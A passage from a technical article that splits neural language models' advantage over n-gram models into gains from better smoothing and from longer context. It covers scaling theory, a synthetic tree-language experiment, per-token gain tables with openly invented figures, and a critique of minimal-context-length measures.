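They expect shallow networks and n-gram models to violate the assumption because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. According to the theory, a network trained on TinyStories needs 3.4 times as much text to extend its horizon from four tokens to eight. With the study's vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, a full table of eight-token contexts has 4.5 × 10^15 times as many entries as one of four-token contexts. The difference is still very large even though most of those contexts never occur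 and Kneser-Ney smoothing helps with the rest.

### What more text should do to the two gains

Cagnetta and colleagues don't compare fixed-window controls with n-gram models, so what follows is an inference from their theory. The inference assumes the theory applies to networks trained separately for each window.

While the training text is still small, the horizon is shorter than a fixed window of k tokens. The fixed-window network N_k and the full-context network F can then use the same tokens, so the context gain is close to zero, and any advantage over count-based models comes from better smoothing.

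Once the horizon is well past k, N_k approaches H_k while F follows the entropy at the horizon. The context gain is then

L(N_k) − L(F) ≈ H_k − H_{n*(P)} = A × (k^(−γ) − n*(P)^(−γ))

where A is the constant in the entropy's power law. This grows with P towards a limit of H_k − H_∞. The smoothing gain, e(C_k) − e(N_k), eventually shrinks to zero, because the number of contexts of length k is finite and counts learn all of them in the end. It may rise before it falls, since with hardly any text neither model has learned much.

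For a four-token window and the TinyStories exponents, the context gain grows as follows. The first row is the least accurate because the calculation assumes that N_4 has already reached H_4.

| Training text, relative to a horizon of 4 tokens | Horizon in tokens | Share of the eventual context gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0% |
| 10 | 15 | 35% |
| 100 | 55 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 203 | 72% |

With a fixed short window, then, more training text should shift the explanation for neural models' advantage from better smoothing to longer context. Chelba and colleagues found a large smoothing gain at four words on the Penn Treebank and none on the One Billion Word Benchmark, which fits this prediction. But their network for the larger corpus was probably too small, so they would have seen little or no gain there even if the prediction were wrong.

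If the window instead grows with the text, so that k always equals the horizon, the context gain stays near zero. Count-based models fall further behind, because the number of contexts grows much faster than the text. Better smoothing then accounts for nearly the whole advantage, however much text there is. A large network's advantage over a 5-gram model will come mostly from longer context, and its advantage over a 20-gram model mostly from better smoothing.

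In experiments by Shi and colleagues, the best context length also grew with the amount of training text. Using a longer context than that raised the loss, whereas in the theory tokens past the horizon make no difference. With little training text, the context gain could therefore be negative instead of zero.

Training all three models on increasingly large subsets of one corpus, with a well-tuned control for each window length and subset, would test the inference directly. As the subsets grow, the smoothing gain should eventually fall for windows of three or four tokens, but the gain for a sixteen-token window should persist to much larger subset sizes.

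### A language with a known best predictor

With an artificial language, researchers can work out the best possible predictor for a given window and see how close a trained network comes to it. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws* (Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues, 2026) does this for text generated from a tree. The root gets a random symbol, either +1 or −1. Each child copies its parent's symbol with probability 0.9 and otherwise gets a random one. With three children per node and eight levels below the root, the bottom row is a text of 6,561 symbols. Neighbouring symbols usually share a recent ancestor, while distant ones may be related only through the root.

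In their analysis, the researchers replaced a transformer that has a k-token context with the optimal predictor that uses only the last k tokens. This predictor's loss is exactly H_k. They then calculated what kind of text it would generate.

One measure is the variance of the sum of all the symbols, which is high if texts tend to lean strongly towards +1 or −1. For d children per node and a copying probability of ρ, the variance divided by the length of the text is proportional to

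(dρ²)^h for the true language with h levels

(dρ²)^w for a window that covers w levels

Here dρ² is 3 × 0.81 = 2.43. A window of 81 symbols covers four of the eight levels, so the variance should be too low by a factor of roughly 2.43^4, or 35, up to a constant factor. The generated text starts to favor one direction but does not sustain it.

The team trained ordinary transformers with context sizes from 16 to 2,048 tokens, and the variance of the models' texts closely followed these predictions. The optimal predictor has no estimation error, so its shortfall comes entirely from the window. The match suggests that most of the transformers' shortfall also comes from the window.

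In a second, stricter language, each node has one of three colours, and a child can never share its parent's colour. With small windows, the transformers almost never produced a sequence that any correctly coloured tree could have generated. The researchers compare this to code in which each function compiles but the whole program doesn't.

These experiments measure generated text rather than loss, so they don't show how much the window raises the loss in nats per token. Two models can match on the variance and still differ in many of their predictions. Punctuation marks that showed where each branch of the tree ended also gave the transformers some help. The comparison includes no counting model, so it can't measure the gain from better smoothing.

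Gaitonde and colleagues also trained transformers to write short notes about the tree into their own output. With a context of only 64 tokens, these models closely matched the true language, because the notes carried information forward from text that had left the window. This isn't a problem for a control that only scores existing text, because that text contains no notes. But it means that even if a short window hurts scoring only slightly on average, we can infer little about how well a model will write long texts, with or without notes.

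### Splitting the gap token by token

The two gains are averages, and the same split works for each token of the test text. If x is the token that actually came next, then

smoothing gain on x = ln N_k(x) − ln C_k(x)

context gain on x = ln F(x) − ln N_k(x)

where N_k(x) is the probability that the fixed-window network gave to x, and so on. Averaged over the test text, these are the usual two gains. For a window of four words, some invented probabilities might be:

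| Next word | Counts | Fixed-window network | Full-context network | Smoothing gain (nats) | Context gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "barked" after "spaniel by the gate" | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 5.70 | 0.29 |
| The councillor's surname | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 7.82 |
| "the" after "at the end of" | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.10 | −0.03 |

Better smoothing explains nearly all of the improvement on "barked", and longer context explains nearly all of it on the surname. We can't tell from a corpus-wide average which explanation applies to a particular prediction.

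If the full-context network gains 3 nats on 2% of tokens and nothing on the rest, the average context gain is 0.06 nats, as small as the gap Sun and Iyyer found on the LAMBADA text. A gain of 0.06 nats on every token would give the same average.

Even for perfect predictors, extra context sometimes lowers the probability of the word that comes next, for example when an article about one councillor suddenly quotes another. A negative gain on one token therefore doesn't mean that something is wrong, because only the average gain over many tokens has to be positive or zero.

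Reporting the average gain on the tokens that gained most from context exaggerates the benefit, because this selection favours tokens on which the full-context network happened to do well or the control happened to do badly. It is safer to select the tokens with one pair of trained networks and measure the gains with another pair.

Vakilian and colleagues report something close to a per-token context gain, although they use the same pretrained model for the short and long contexts. They count a token as needing long context if its probability given the whole text is at least 0.37 and at least e² (about 7.4) times its probability given only the last 32 tokens. They applied this rule to 5,000 samples from government reports with 100 to 1,000 tokens of context, and their detection rates imply that about 5% of the tokens qualified. Each of these tokens has a gain of at least 2 nats, so together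 they add at least 0.1 nats to the average. Some of that may come from the model having had little training on truncated text.

### How much context is enough?

The main measure of Vakilian and colleagues is the minimal context length, the smallest number of preceding tokens with which the model ranks the actual next token first and gives it a probability at least 0.2 higher than the runner-up's. In documents of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens, they found that 96 tokens were enough in 75–80% of cases. The pattern was similar in other languages, in mathematics and in computer code, and it didn't depend on whether the token began a word or continued one.

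There are several reasons not to conclude that text more than 96 tokens back matters for only a fifth to a quarter of predictions.

The measure is defined only for tokens that the model predicts correctly and with confidence. If distant text raises a word's probability from 0.02 to 0.10, the gain is 1.6 nats, but the word is excluded from the sample because it is never the model's top choice. The measure also leaves out any improvement from adding more context after the model first predicts the word correctly. A word with a probability of 0.5 given the last 32 tokens and 0.99 given the whole document counts as needing only 32 tokens, although the rest of the document raises its log-probability by 0.68 nats.

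Vakilian and colleagues recognised this problem and tried a stricter measure. It asks how much context the model needs before its probabilities for all the possible next tokens are close to those it gives with the full text. This doesn't depend on which word came next, so it also covers predictions that turn out to be wrong. For LLaMA-3-8B, the share of cases in which a short context is enough falls by roughly half:

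| Text | Context in tokens | Right word, with confidence | Similar probabilities overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports | 96 | 75% | 36% |
| News articles | 64 | 81% | 45% |
| Wikipedia | 64 | 78% | 32% |

The two columns measure different things. The stricter figures depend on how close "similar" has to be, and they count every change in the probabilities as important, even one that makes the prediction worse.

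These measurements also don't apply to a four-word window. Vakilian and colleagues tested no context shorter than 32 tokens when measuring minimal context length, so a word that needs two tokens of context gets the same score as one that needs thirty. Most of the interesting differences for comparisons with n-gram models lie below 32 tokens.
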